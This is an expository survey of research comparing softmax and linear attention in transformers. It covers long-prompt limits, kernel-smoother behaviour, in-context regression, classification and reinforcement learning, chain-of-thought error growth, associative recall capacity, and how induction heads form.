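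*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper estimate based on the attention horizon H, which is the largest query-key score between two tokens one standard deviation from the mean. For Gaussian tokens, the predicted error in the layer's average output falls as N^(−β), where N is the number of tokens and β = 1/(2(1 + H²)). Simulations agree closely over a wide range of H. Halving the error takes about four times as many tokens when H is near 0, 16 times as many when it is 1, and 1,024 times as many when it is 2. The two-head networks had scores scaled by only 0.13, which would put them close to the fastest case.

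### Carrying over results about training

Boursier and Boyer also prove that the gradients of softmax attention approach those of its infinite-prompt limit as the prompt grows. Similar outputs alone would not be enough to carry over a theorem about training, because gradient descent follows slopes, and two functions can have nearly the same values but different slopes. A smooth curve and a finely rippled copy of it are an example.

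They then compare two layers with the same starting weights, one trained on finite prompts and one on endless prompts. By some time T, the endless-prompt layer's loss has almost reached its final value. If the finite prompts are long enough, the gradients are so similar that the two sets of weights are still close at time T. After that, the finite-prompt layer's loss cannot rise, because it is trained by gradient descent with very small steps. So for any tolerance ε, there is a prompt length beyond which softmax attention ends with a loss at most ε above that of the endless-prompt layer.

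For Gaussian regression, this lets them reuse the proof by Ruiqi Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that linear attention converges to the best predictor. They conclude that a softmax layer trained on sufficiently long prompts comes within ε of the lowest possible loss. The theorem assumes merged key and query matrices and a particular small initialization, but it holds for inputs with any invertible covariance. Chen and colleagues had earlier proved explicit rates for softmax attention, but only for inputs that vary equally in all directions.

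The theorem guarantees more about the loss than about the weights. The two layers' weights are close at time T, but for a fixed prompt length, the theorem doesn't rule out that they drift apart later. It also doesn't give a formula for how long the prompt must be for a given ε.

The gradient bounds extend to separate key and query matrices. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that, with separate matrices, the loss falls in several drops for softmax attention, as it does for linear attention. But the argument is harder to make when training has long plateaus, because small differences between the two paths have more time to grow.

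Boursier and Boyer tested the predictions with separate matrices and standard random starting weights, a setup the theorem doesn't cover. They used five-dimensional inputs and label noise of variance 0.1. The softmax and linear layers started from the same weights, were trained on the same data, and were tested at the prompt length used in training. As prompts grew longer, the two layers' outputs, gradients and training paths became more alike. Linear attention had the lower final error at every prompt length tested, but the gap shrank as prompts grew longer, and both errors approached the noise level.

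He and colleagues found that softmax attention did better than linear attention at new prompt lengths, but in this comparison the lengths were fixed and linear attention's output was divided by the number of examples. The softmax layer here also had only one head, whose output is affected by the average label in a finite prompt. Adding an opposite head would probably remove much of the gap between softmax and linear attention.

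Correlated inputs gave similar results, but only with longer prompts. With short prompts, the distance between the training paths changed erratically. Linear attention trained less stably than softmax attention. Some of its runs failed, and the researchers had to repeat them with other random seeds.

### How far real prompts are from the theorem

The conclusion that softmax acts linearly requires independent tokens, a Gaussian distribution, a single attention layer and long prompts. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) also uses this long-prompt limit, to transfer optimization results from a linear operator to softmax attention when prompts are sufficiently long. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) shows that, in its setting, a softmax head and a linear head with the same parameters have the same limit if the values contain no constant term.

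The Gaussian condition makes the limit linear. Much of Boursier and Boyer's theory holds for any distribution without heavy tails, but the limit can be nonlinear for non-Gaussian distributions. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, calculate this limit for tokens that form several Gaussian clusters with the same covariance. The output is a linear function of the query plus a weighted average of the cluster centres, with weights that depend on the query.

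For example, suppose half the tokens are numbers centred on 3 and the other half on −3, with variance 1 in each cluster. If the score is the product of token and query, and the values are the tokens themselves, softmax attention outputs z + 3 tanh(3z) for a query z, and linear attention outputs 10z. These outputs are close at z = 0.1 (0.97 and 1) but far apart at z = 1 (3.99 and 10). At z = 1, softmax attention puts nearly all its weight on the query's cluster, while linear attention mixes the clusters in the same proportions for every query.

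Whether this matters depends on the task. Gabet and colleagues show that one softmax head can represent the best classifier for two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, which has a linear boundary. But to remove noise from a clustered token, the layer has to decide which cluster the token came from. Two softmax heads can remove the noise optimally, while no number of linear heads comes close to optimal.

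Text departs from the assumptions. Words in a passage depend on one another, and Bohbot and colleagues suggest that skewed, heavy-tailed or otherwise uneven embeddings explain why real tokens don't behave like Gaussian ones when attention is very selective. They measured convergence in BigBird and BERT, two transformer models of text, on news and on Wikipedia articles in three languages. They used collections of about 500,000 tokens to approximate an infinite prompt, and random samples of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens as finite prompts. The error fell more slowly than 1/√N, and more slowly still in layers with a larger attention horizon.

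Random sampling makes the tokens independent by design, so the researchers also tried samples that kept each token's neighbours, and saw the same slowdown. The error has little effect on some tasks. When sorting scientific papers into 11 categories, BigBird was 86.4% accurate with full attention and 84.5% with a random quarter of the tokens. But these experiments measure convergence to whatever function attention computes on the whole text, which need not be linear, so they are evidence about prompt length and don't show that linear attention could replace softmax in these models.

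The theorems about training cover only one attention layer, and depth also complicates the analysis. With an infinitely long prompt of Gaussian tokens, an attention layer's outputs are also Gaussian, so a stack of such layers would stay tractable. But in a finite prompt, each layer's outputs depend on one another, and the MLPs between attention layers generally make the tokens non-Gaussian.

Linear theory can also misestimate the strength of predictions at ordinary prompt lengths. *In-context classification* (2026) compares a theory of linear attention with trained networks that classify a query from examples. The theory closely described fully trained linear attention. Softmax attention behaved similarly in some respects, but its logits varied noticeably less than the theory's. Its loss was lower than the theory's at one level of task diversity and higher at a greater level.

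### Repeated steps in a chain of thought

Models that agree on one step may still disagree after many, because small differences can accumulate. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate results before its answer, provides a way to test this. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a linear attention layer that estimates the hidden rule w itself. The layer adds its estimate to the prompt as a new token, reads it back and improves it. Each pass applies the same learned matrix to the gradient for the examples in the prompt.

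More passes can make the estimate worse. Suppose each pass halves the error in nine of ten directions but multiplies it by 1.1 in the other, where training has left the step slightly wrong. If the squared error starts at 1 in each direction, the total falls from 10 to 1.9 after three passes, then rises to 45 by the twentieth. Takanami and Pehlevan call this overthinking, and their theory predicts it when the layer has trained on too few different tasks. For 50-dimensional inputs without label noise, the threshold is 175 tasks if each prompt has 100 examples and 79 if it has 200.

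Above the threshold, the error falls exponentially towards zero if there are more examples than dimensions. If there are fewer, the prompt does not determine w, and the error levels off. With half as many examples as dimensions and very many training tasks, half of the initial squared error remains.

The researchers then trained full linear attention and softmax attention on 50-dimensional inputs and ran them for 20 passes. Both showed all three patterns. Overthinking was most prominent with few training tasks, and with more tasks the error either kept falling or levelled off, depending on the number of examples. Linear attention's error fell almost exponentially, as predicted, while softmax attention's fell more gradually. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that softmax's normalization limits the size of each update, which would follow from the averaging limit.

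In the first study, the layer learned to predict the final rule in one pass. A second paper, *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026), instead trains it on the intermediate steps of gradient descent. The first step of each training sequence starts from zero, so it gives no information about how to correct an existing estimate. In the theory, if the number of later steps across all tasks exceeds both D and D²/N, the layer learns the exact procedure and can continue it beyond the length of the training sequences.

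With too few of these steps, and more examples than dimensions, the layer learns to correct its estimate in only some directions. In the others, it adds the same update at every pass without correction, so the error grows linearly with the number of passes and the squared error grows quadratically. With short prompts, the layer can instead amplify its errors exponentially, and more training steps can make this worse before they make it better. Takanami and Pehlevan report the same qualitative behaviours in fully trained linear attention and in softmax attention with several heads.

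## When softmax attention learns a different predictor

Softmax attention behaves like linear attention mainly on tasks where a hidden linear rule generates the labels. When the task involves nonlinear functions or categories, trained softmax layers usually predict from the examples closest to the query.

### A weighted average of neighbours

Suppose every input has length one and the query-key scores are c xₙ·x_q, where training sets the positive number c. For such vectors, xₙ·x_q equals 1 − ½‖xₙ − x_q‖², so a softmax head that copies labels outputs

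ŷ = Σₙ yₙ K(xₙ, x_q) / Σₙ K(xₙ, x_q), where K(x, x′) = exp(−c‖x − x′‖²/2).

Statisticians call this a kernel smoother, or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which was introduced in two papers from 1964. The kernel K turns the distance between two inputs into a weight, and the prediction is the weighted average of the labels.

If the query is at 0 degrees on a circle and the examples are at 10, 60 and 180 degrees, softmax with c = 10 gives the nearest example about 127 times the weight of the second and 400 million times the weight of the third. In linear attention, the weights are proportional to the cosines of the angles, which are 0.98, 0.5 and −1, so the most distant example has a negative weight that is the largest in magnitude. Doubling the scores squares the ratios between the softmax weights, so 127 becomes about 16,000, but leaves the ratios between the linear weights unchanged.

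The negative weight makes sense for a linear rule, which gives opposite inputs opposite labels. The negative weight fails for a curve such as y = cos 2θ, where θ is the angle on the circle, because opposite points have the same label. If the prompt contains many evenly spread examples, their contributions to linear attention cancel, so linear attention predicts zero for every query. Softmax attention predicts 0.81 cos 2θ with c = 10 and 0.98 cos 2θ with c = 100.

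With a larger c, the predictor follows the curve more closely but averages over fewer examples. In a prompt of 100 examples, when c = 10, label noise affects the prediction about as much as it would a plain average of 18 labels. When c = 100, the equivalent is an average of about six labels. The best c therefore depends on how steep the function is and how noisy the labels are.

### Windows that fit the training tasks

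Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, prove how the best c depends on the training tasks. Their prompts have n examples on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with label noise of variance σ². Each task is a random function with one slope on each side of a plane, plus an offset:

f(x) = l₁ ReLU(w·x) + l₂ ReLU(−w·x) + b.

The numbers l₁, l₂ and b are uniform between −L and L, so L is the steepest slope that can occur. If n is large enough and the noise is neither extremely weak nor extremely strong, the best merged key-query matrix is c times the identity. Up to constants that depend only on d,

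Λ^(1/(d+2)) ≤ c ≤ Λ^(2/(d+2)), where Λ = nL²/σ².

The examples with substantial weight lie within about 1/√c of the query, a region Collins and colleagues call the attention window. The window narrows for steeper functions and longer prompts and widens when labels are noisier.

The proof balances two sources of error. At the edge of the window, the function can differ from its value at the query by about L/√c, which adds at most about L²/c to the squared error. The window contains roughly a c^(−d/2) share of the examples, so noise adds about σ²c^(d/2)/n. The sum is smallest when c is proportional to Λ^(2/(d+2)), which is the upper bound. The lower bound is looser because the first term can be as small as L²/c².

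The exponents in both bounds probably need a small correction, with d + 1 in place of d + 2, because the surface of a sphere in d dimensions has d − 1 dimensions and the paper's own calculation of areas ends with the power (d − 1)/2. Either way, the bounds depend only weakly on how steep the tasks are. In five dimensions, making the tasks ten times as steep raises the published bounds on c by factors of only 1.9 and 3.7.

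The experiments support the direction of each effect. Collins and colleagues trained single softmax heads on five-dimensional inputs, using the two-slope functions and cosines of the form cos(L w·x). The key-query matrix grew larger as L rose from 0 to 3.2. It grew more slowly with noisier labels and faster with longer prompts. The researchers tracked this growth over 2,000 training steps but did not measure the exponents.

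A second experiment tested whether the heads had learned more than a scale. With 200 examples per prompt, heads trained on linear functions with an offset, two-slope functions or cosines, all with L = 1, did about equally well on all three families. On cosines with L = 1, heads trained on the linear family with L = 1 did well, while heads trained on cosines with L = 0.1 or L = 10 did much worse. Matching the steepness of the test functions thus mattered more than matching their shape. The weights fix the window's width, so the head cannot adjust it for a prompt whose function is unusually flat or steep.

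### What linear attention lacks

Collins and colleagues also prove that linear attention has an expected squared error of at least L²/3 on the two-slope tasks for any prompt length, and they take this as evidence that the softmax window is necessary. But the bound reflects linear attention's inability to reproduce the offset b more than its lack of a window. L²/3 is the variance of b, and linear attention misses b because its predictions average to zero over evenly spread queries. A softmax head can reproduce a constant label with a window of any width because its weights sum to one.

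Without the offset, a smaller error would remain. Linear attention's output changes sign when the query does, so it cannot represent the even part of the target, ½(l₁ + l₂)|w·x|. The mean square of this part is L²/(6d). In five dimensions that is L²/30, a tenth of the published bound.

The same symmetry helps explain an experiment on irrelevant inputs. When the labels depend linearly on only a few directions, the best softmax key-query matrix ignores the others. The proof covers only a restricted set of matrices and requires either noiseless labels or prompts with two examples. Collins and colleagues trained both kinds of attention on ten-dimensional inputs in which only two directions affected the labels. Softmax attention found these directions for linear functions with an offset, quadratic functions and cosines, while linear attention learned no meaningful structure.

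The quadratic functions and cosines were even, so linear attention could do no better than predict zero. The remaining tasks added 2 to every label, while the varying part was never larger than 1. Linear attention can learn to treat directions differently on more suitable tasks, as Ahn and colleagues' preconditioners show.

### Classification as a step in kernel space

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) describes an average of this kind as gradient descent. Each prompt has five hidden class vectors, chosen at random on the unit sphere, and 100 examples, 20 from each class. An input belongs to the class with the nearest vector. The network has one attention head, which gives each class a score, and a final softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities.

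Consider a linear classifier that starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. At the start, all classes have the same probability. Each example raises the score of its own class and lowers all the scores by an equal amount, which does not affect the probabilities. After a step of size η, the score of a class is therefore

(η/n) Σᵢ xᵢ·x_q, summed over the examples in that class.

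Linear attention can directly compute a gradient step for a linear classifier, using the dot products xᵢ·x_q. Replacing xᵢ·x_q with a kernel K(xᵢ, x_q) gives a gradient step for a classifier that is linear in a longer list of features. On a circle, the dot product supplies only waves of frequency 1, while the Gaussian kernel supplies waves of every frequency. This is why softmax attention could follow cos 2θ, which has frequency 2.

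Softmax attention also divides by the sum of K over all the examples, so a class's score becomes a learned constant A times that class's share of the attention. This is equivalent to a kernel gradient step of size An / Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x_q), which shrinks when the query has many close neighbours.

Suppose one query has 15 equally close neighbours from class A and five from class B, while another has four from class A and none from class B. If each neighbour adds a fixed 0.4 to its class's score, the probabilities of class A are 98% and 83%, so the prediction is more confident for the query whose neighbours are from both classes. If the neighbours instead split a total score of 4 equally, the probabilities are 88% and 98%.

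The networks learned these solutions in training. In five dimensions, trained linear attention closely matched one ordinary gradient step, and softmax attention closely matched the kernel step with an adaptive size. The loss and the probability of the correct class on individual prompts also matched. In three dimensions, the weights of one softmax network implied a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.30, or about 17 degrees on the sphere. The match was looser in ten dimensions, where the constant A was still growing when training stopped.

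In a minority of runs, mostly those with few classes, the head attended to the most distant examples and subtracted their labels. The negative heads described by He et al. do the same in regression, but always alongside a positive head.

### Separating the width from the step size

Softmax attention can learn the width of its kernel, and its step size adapts to the prompt. Either property could give it an advantage over linear attention. To separate their effects, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four predictors.

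| Predictor | Kernel width suits the task | Step size adapts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | No | No | Worse than full softmax attention |
| Softmax attention with a fixed, wide kernel | No | Yes | Little benefit from the adaptive step |
| Kernel gradient step | Yes | No | Nearly the accuracy of full softmax attention, but higher loss |
| Full softmax attention | Yes | Yes | High accuracy and lower loss |

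The kernel step lost so little accuracy because the adaptive step multiplies all class scores by the same positive number. At a given kernel width, this changes only the confidence, not which class has the highest score. A fixed step has to be a compromise, since a larger one increases confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

The researchers tested this explanation on 3,996 prompts with unevenly spread examples, placing the query in either the densest or the sparsest part of each prompt. The best step size differed between the two positions, and the adaptive formula followed the difference.

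Linear attention fails here even though a linear classifier can label every input correctly. On the unit sphere, the nearest class vector is the one with the largest dot product with the input. But one gradient step from zero compares the query with the average example of each class, and that average need not point towards the class vector. The kernel thus compensates for having only one step. More linear layers might narrow the gap, but the experiments do not test this.

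### Noisy categories

When labels are random, a classifier has to estimate probabilities as well as choose the more likely class. *In-context classification* studies two classes for which the true logit, the log-odds of the first class, is a linear function of the input. Its theory of linear attention splits the predicted logit into a rescaled copy of the true logit and two kinds of noise. One comes from the prompt's limited length, and the other comes from a limited training set, which makes the layer treat some directions differently from others.

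The theory uses a reduced set of parameters, but fully trained linear attention in 16 dimensions differed from it only slightly. The differences appeared in the tails of the logit distribution when prompts were short and training data was scarce.

The softmax networks had 32-dimensional inputs, and their logits varied less than both the true logits and the theory's. Longer prompts increased this variation and brought the logits closer to the true ones, while more training prompts reduced it. Softmax attention had a lower loss than the theory with about 5,000 training prompts but a higher loss with about 20,000.

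These results compare a trained softmax network with a formula, not with a linear network trained in the same way. The softmax training also used weight decay and early stopping, both of which can keep logits small. Because the true logit is linear in the input, there is no curvature for a narrow kernel to fit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which architecture would do better on tasks where the true logit is nonlinear.

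### Estimating values in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states and receives rewards. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Temporal difference (TD) learning estimates these values from recorded moves. After a move from s to s′ with reward R, it changes the estimate v(s) in proportion to the TD error,

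R + γv(s′) − v(s).

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1, v(s′) = 2 and v(s) = 1, the error is 1.8, so v(s) should rise.

Earlier work had shown that linear attention can perform one TD update per layer on moves recorded in the prompt. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also trained three-layer softmax transformers and found they behaved much like linear TD, which estimates value as a linear function of a state's features.

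*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact construction for softmax. Each layer updates a state's value by a weighted average of the recorded TD errors, with more weight on errors from moves that began in similar states. One head updates the current values, and a second stores the discounted values of the next states.

Much of the linear account still holds. Each layer performs one update, the value matrix adds the reward and the discounted next value and subtracts the current value, and the key-query matrix compares state features. Xie and colleagues trained three-layer networks on random versions of Boyan's chain, a small benchmark, and found the expected signs in the value matrix and a nearly diagonal key-query matrix. They had restricted some weights in advance to protect the stored features and rewards.

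The convergence guarantee is specific to softmax. It requires more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention to fall on moves that began in that state, which is more than 95% when γ = 0.9. The method is then close to keeping a separate table entry for each state. In the trained networks, too, the expected signs appeared only after attention became fairly concentrated.

Under this condition, the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, down to a floor that falls as 1/√n for n recorded moves. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed factor is no better than 0.95. At best, this guarantees that fifteen layers reduce the error to 46% of its initial value, although they may do better in practice.

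Xie and colleagues also prove that their weights minimize a training objective in the limit of long prompts and then many layers. For L layers and prompts of length n, the bound includes a term proportional to L(2 + γ)^(2L)/n. With 15 layers and γ = 0.9, the numerator is about 10¹⁵, so the bound is of little use at ordinary prompt lengths. The proof also doesn't show that training reaches these weights.

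### One method or two

Softmax attention can also perform gradient descent without smoothing over neighbours. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, put a classifier's current weights θ at the query position, where the earlier examples had a new input. Each label yᵢ is 1 or −1, and the prompt stores the products zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. For the loss (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ), the negative gradient divided by the loss is

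Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ).

This is a softmax average with scores −θ·zᵢ. A layer that adds a multiple of it to θ takes one step of normalized gradient descent. If θ = (1, 0) and the stored products are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the second example, which θ misclassifies, gets 95% of the weight. The exponential now gives more weight to misclassified examples instead of examples near a query, and the result is an ordinary linear classifier.

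Zhang and Cao prove that if the classes are linearly separable, the direction of θ converges to the maximum-margin solution with more layers. They also prove that a single layer trained to imitate a plain gradient step learns the normalized step. These results strongly support the view that both kinds of attention perform gradient descent, at least when the network stores and updates an explicit classifier.

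Calling the kernel smoother gradient descent is less informative. One gradient step from zero with any kernel produces a sum of labels weighted by that kernel. If the step size may also depend on the query, many methods of local averaging count as gradient descent. We can therefore predict little from the description until we specify the kernel. Collins and colleagues don't reject the gradient account, but they consider the nearest-neighbour explanation simpler.

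In finer detail, the methods differ. Linear attention can condense the prompt into one average of labels times inputs before using the query, while a kernel smoother with a narrow window needs the individual examples. Changing the label of an example opposite the query shifts the linear prediction as much as changing the label of an example at the query, but with a narrow softmax kernel, only the change at the query matters. The two circuits can still look almost the same, with a key-query matrix close to a multiple of the identity and a value matrix that copies the label.

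The size of the scores determines which description fits softmax attention better. When the scores are small, a pair of opposite heads can perform the centred gradient step from linear regression. In the positive head of He and colleagues' two-head network, an example identical to a typical query got about 1.9 times the weight of an example at right angles to that query. In Dragutinović and colleagues' three-dimensional classifier, the ratio was about 59,000.

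## Copying and recall with softmax and linear attention

A softmax head with a narrow enough kernel copies from a single position instead of averaging. Language models rely on this constantly. After reading the name Tim Rice, a model can predict Rice when Tim appears again, even if the name never occurred in its training data. Researchers call this skill associative recall. The text supplies pairs of keys and values (here Tim and Rice), and the model should retrieve the value when its key is repeated.

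### The induction head

Transformers recall such pairs with an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the text "Tim Rice wrote the words. Tim", the circuit finds the first "Tim" and copies "Rice". This requires two attention layers.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies each token into the position after it. The position of Rice now also records that Tim came before.
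2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final Tim searches for a position that records Tim as its predecessor. It finds Rice and copies it.

One layer isn't enough, because the position of Rice initially contains no information about Tim for the second Tim to match. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports this split in a trained two-layer model, where the two kinds of head separated just as the loss dropped. Single-layer models failed the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs.

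Both steps need one position to receive nearly all the attention weight. Softmax makes this easy because raising one position's score lowers the weight on the others, which doesn't happen in linear attention.

### Why stored pairs interfere

Linear attention can process a text without keeping its tokens. It adds up one matrix,

S = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ,

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors at position i. For a query q it returns Sᵀq = Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ. If keys have d_k entries and values d_v, then S has d_k × d_v entries however long the text is. This keeps the cost per token constant, and it loses nothing in regression, where a gradient step uses only the sum anyway. In recall it mixes up the pairs.

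At most two keys in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. For example, suppose three keys of length one lie at 0, 45 and −45 degrees, and the first has the value red while the other two have the value blue. A query for the first key gets scores of 1, 0.71 and 0.71, so linear attention returns one part red and 1.41 parts blue, and the model answers blue. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the answer, because red and blue grow by the same factor. Softmax gives red 90% of the weight when the scores are multiplied by 10, and 99.4% when they are multiplied by 20.

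DeltaNet, a newer form of linear attention, reads what S already holds for a key and writes only the correction. This stops repeated writes to the same key from adding up, but it doesn't increase the capacity of S. If the three pairs arrive in the order above, the first blue pair halves the red that the first key retrieves, and the second removes the rest. *Direct access attention* (2026) describes the gain from this rule as "interference removed rather than slots added".

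How many key-value pairs fit in memory depends on what counts as recall. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) calculates that in linear attention, the noise in a retrieved value grows with the number of pairs N and shrinks with d_k, so retrieving a clean value requires d_k to be at least of order N. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) finds the same limit and shows that squaring the interference between keys raises the limit on N to order d_k². Softmax attention's capacity grows exponentially as the scores are scaled up, provided the right key keeps a fixed lead over the others.

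A language model needs less than a clean value, since the right token only has to outscore the wrong ones. With random keys and values of length one, the right token scores about 1, and each wrong token gets noise of typical size √(N/(d_k d_v)). The largest of V such noise terms is about √(2 ln V) times the typical one. Recall should therefore work up to roughly

N = d_k d_v / (2 ln V),

which for 4,096 possible values is one pair for every 17 entries of S. On this rough estimate, the capacity depends on the size of the whole matrix and not just on the length of the keys.

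### Early comparisons

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that attention-free language models do worse than attention models mainly at recall. They trained 17 models and looked separately at tokens that complete a rare word pair already seen in the same text. These were 6.4% of the tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the attention-free models and attention. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted them better than an attention-free model with 1.4 billion. The attention-free models were mostly gated convolutions, which mix positions with fixed filters, so the study shows the effect of removing attention altogether and doesn't isolate the effect of removing softmax.

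*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings, whereas any model with a fixed-size state must fail once the string is long enough, because a state of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ strings. For instance, a state with 1,024 entries of 16 bits each can store at most 1,365 random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The paper also reports that pretrained transformers were far better than state space models at copying and retrieving from a text. State space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent networks that compress the text into a fixed-size state, much as linear attention does.

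### Capacity that training leaves unused

Trained networks stay well below the counting limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small networks only on recall and found that plain linear attention and DeltaNet retrieved about one pair per 32 entries of the state. The ratio barely changed when they varied the number of parameters or the shape of the heads. With a vocabulary four times as large, it fell to one pair per 36 entries, about the drop that the logarithm in the estimate above predicts. On random strings, a state of 1,024 entries held about 34 tokens, a fortieth of what 16-bit entries could store.

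Even so, a single layer at the size used in a language model can store many pairs. When trained on 4,096 pairs, a layer retrieved 3,442 of them with DeltaNet and 3,018 with plain linear attention.

Language models with linear attention use little of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on web text, one with softmax attention and four with different kinds of linear attention. On most tokens the losses were nearly equal. The exception was rare tokens that had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. On these, the linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats (units of loss using natural logarithms) higher when the token just before them was the same both times, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher when it differed. Softmax therefore has its largest advantage when the preceding token repeats, which is the case an induction head handles.

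Copying shows the same gap. When a passage of 2,048 tokens was repeated, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet predicted the copy barely better than it would have without seeing the original. After further training on copying alone, it reached 99.8% at that length with the same state size, but its accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

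A gentler intervention also worked. For the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within the text and gave more weight to tokens that the longer context had helped to predict. All four linear models then matched the ordinary softmax model's loss on distant repeated pairs, with somewhat worse general language modelling. The comparison isn't quite fair, because softmax models also improve with such training, but it does show that much of the problem lies in the training path. Repeated rare pairs make up only 1.7% of tokens in this web text, which is apparently too weak a training signal for linear attention to learn to use them.

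### Whether recurrent models learn the same circuit

Good recall doesn't show how a network finds the answer. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) investigated how small models do it, using prompts with 32 key-value pairs. They corrupted the key that matched the query, then restored the original activity at one position after the first layer. If restoring it at the value's position brings back the right answer, the first layer has attached the key to its value, as in an induction head. If restoring it works only at the query's position, the first layer has already completed the lookup.

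Softmax transformers passed the first test. So did Based, which alternates linear attention with short convolutions that mix each token with a few tokens before it. Based gave the right answer a probability of up to 98.9%. Mamba and DeltaNet reached 90% and 85%, and mostly did the lookup in one layer. So linear attention can perform the second step of induction well when another component performs the first.

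Mamba depends on the same component. It failed completely when Aryaman Arora and colleagues shortened its convolution from two tokens to one, so that it no longer included the previous token. On a harder task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer induction circuit instead. The circuit that forms therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

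Liu, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *LAWCAT*, add short convolutions for a similar reason when they convert pretrained transformers to linear attention. Their converted Mistral-7B, trained on texts of about 1,000 tokens, found a passkey in 22,000 tokens more than 90% of the time. But finding a single passkey tests how long a memory lasts and hardly tests interference between many stored items.

### Gather and aggregate

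*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes a related two-step circuit in large pretrained models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with answers A to D, a gather head condenses each option into its last token. At the end of the prompt, a later aggregate head compares these summaries and retrieves the letter of the best one. In a pruned version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 66% with one head of each kind in the last two layers. Removing either head reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing.

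The same circuit forms in recurrent models. Bick and colleagues pruned two of them, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, and restricted the remaining heads to gathering and aggregating. Accuracy on MMLU didn't fall. Llamba is the weaker evidence because, unlike Falcon-Mamba, it was trained to imitate Llama's layers and may have inherited the circuit.

The circuit fails mainly at the aggregate step. The recurrent heads put weight on the right summary but also on its neighbours, so the recurrent models need more aggregate heads. The pruned Llama reached 98% of its full score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

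The most direct evidence comes from putting Llama's attention back into a model trained to imitate Llama. Bick and colleagues built a Llamba by training each layer separately to match Llama's. It kept most of Llama's knowledge, scoring 64% against Llama's 69% on tests that need little retrieval, but it scored only 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's attention in layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%, and restoring a single head from that layer raised it to 44%. Restoring attention in most other layers made no difference or lowered the score.

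These results seem to contradict those of Aryaman Arora and colleagues, who found different mechanisms in transformers and most recurrent models. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier set-up, in which models had at most three layers and were trained on synthetic tasks. Whether the mechanisms match also depends on the level of comparison. Large models of both kinds use the same algorithm, first collecting and then selecting, but their circuits differ because the recurrent models divide the selection among several blurred heads.

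### How induction heads form

Theories of how training builds an induction head mostly keep softmax and remove other parts of the transformer. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, dropped the MLPs and normalization and merged the key and query matrices. They also disentangled the network, so that each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two. They fixed most of the weights at zero and trained the two attention layers one after the other.

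Their sequences are Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before, with new transition probabilities for every prompt. They prove that the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. The gradient for each pair of positions reflects how much information one token carries about the other. A token two places back can influence the current token only through the one in between, so it carries less information about the current token than the previous token does. The previous token's weight therefore grows fastest. The second layer then learns to match the current token to its earlier occurrences, and the network predicts by averaging over the tokens that followed them.

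In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained all the layers of a similar network together, starting from zero weights. Each prompt contains N items with their labels, then repeats one of the items as the query. For data that look the same after rotation, they prove that the weights stay in a 19-dimensional space regardless of the network's size. In experiments, only three of these dimensions mattered. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the query attend to the label whose item matches, and the third outputs that label.

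When only these three are trained, they emerge in reverse order. The output emerges first, after a time proportional to the number of pairs, N, because untrained attention returns an average that already contains the right label. The second layer's matching emerges next and the first layer last, both after a time proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs should make them take about four times as long.

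This is consistent with the account of Nichani and colleagues, although they trained the first layer first. They started the second layer with a small amount of matching already in place, and without it the first layer would receive no gradient. In both accounts, the first layer can learn only once the second can use its output.

Researchers have done only limited tests of the predictions outside the simplified models. Muşat and colleagues found the predicted weight pattern in an ordinary two-layer transformer with separate matrices and no MLPs, but they checked the N² law only in the simplified one. Nichani and colleagues found their pattern when they trained all the weights of the disentangled network. That network can express the same functions as a standard attention-only transformer, but training may not follow the same path in both.

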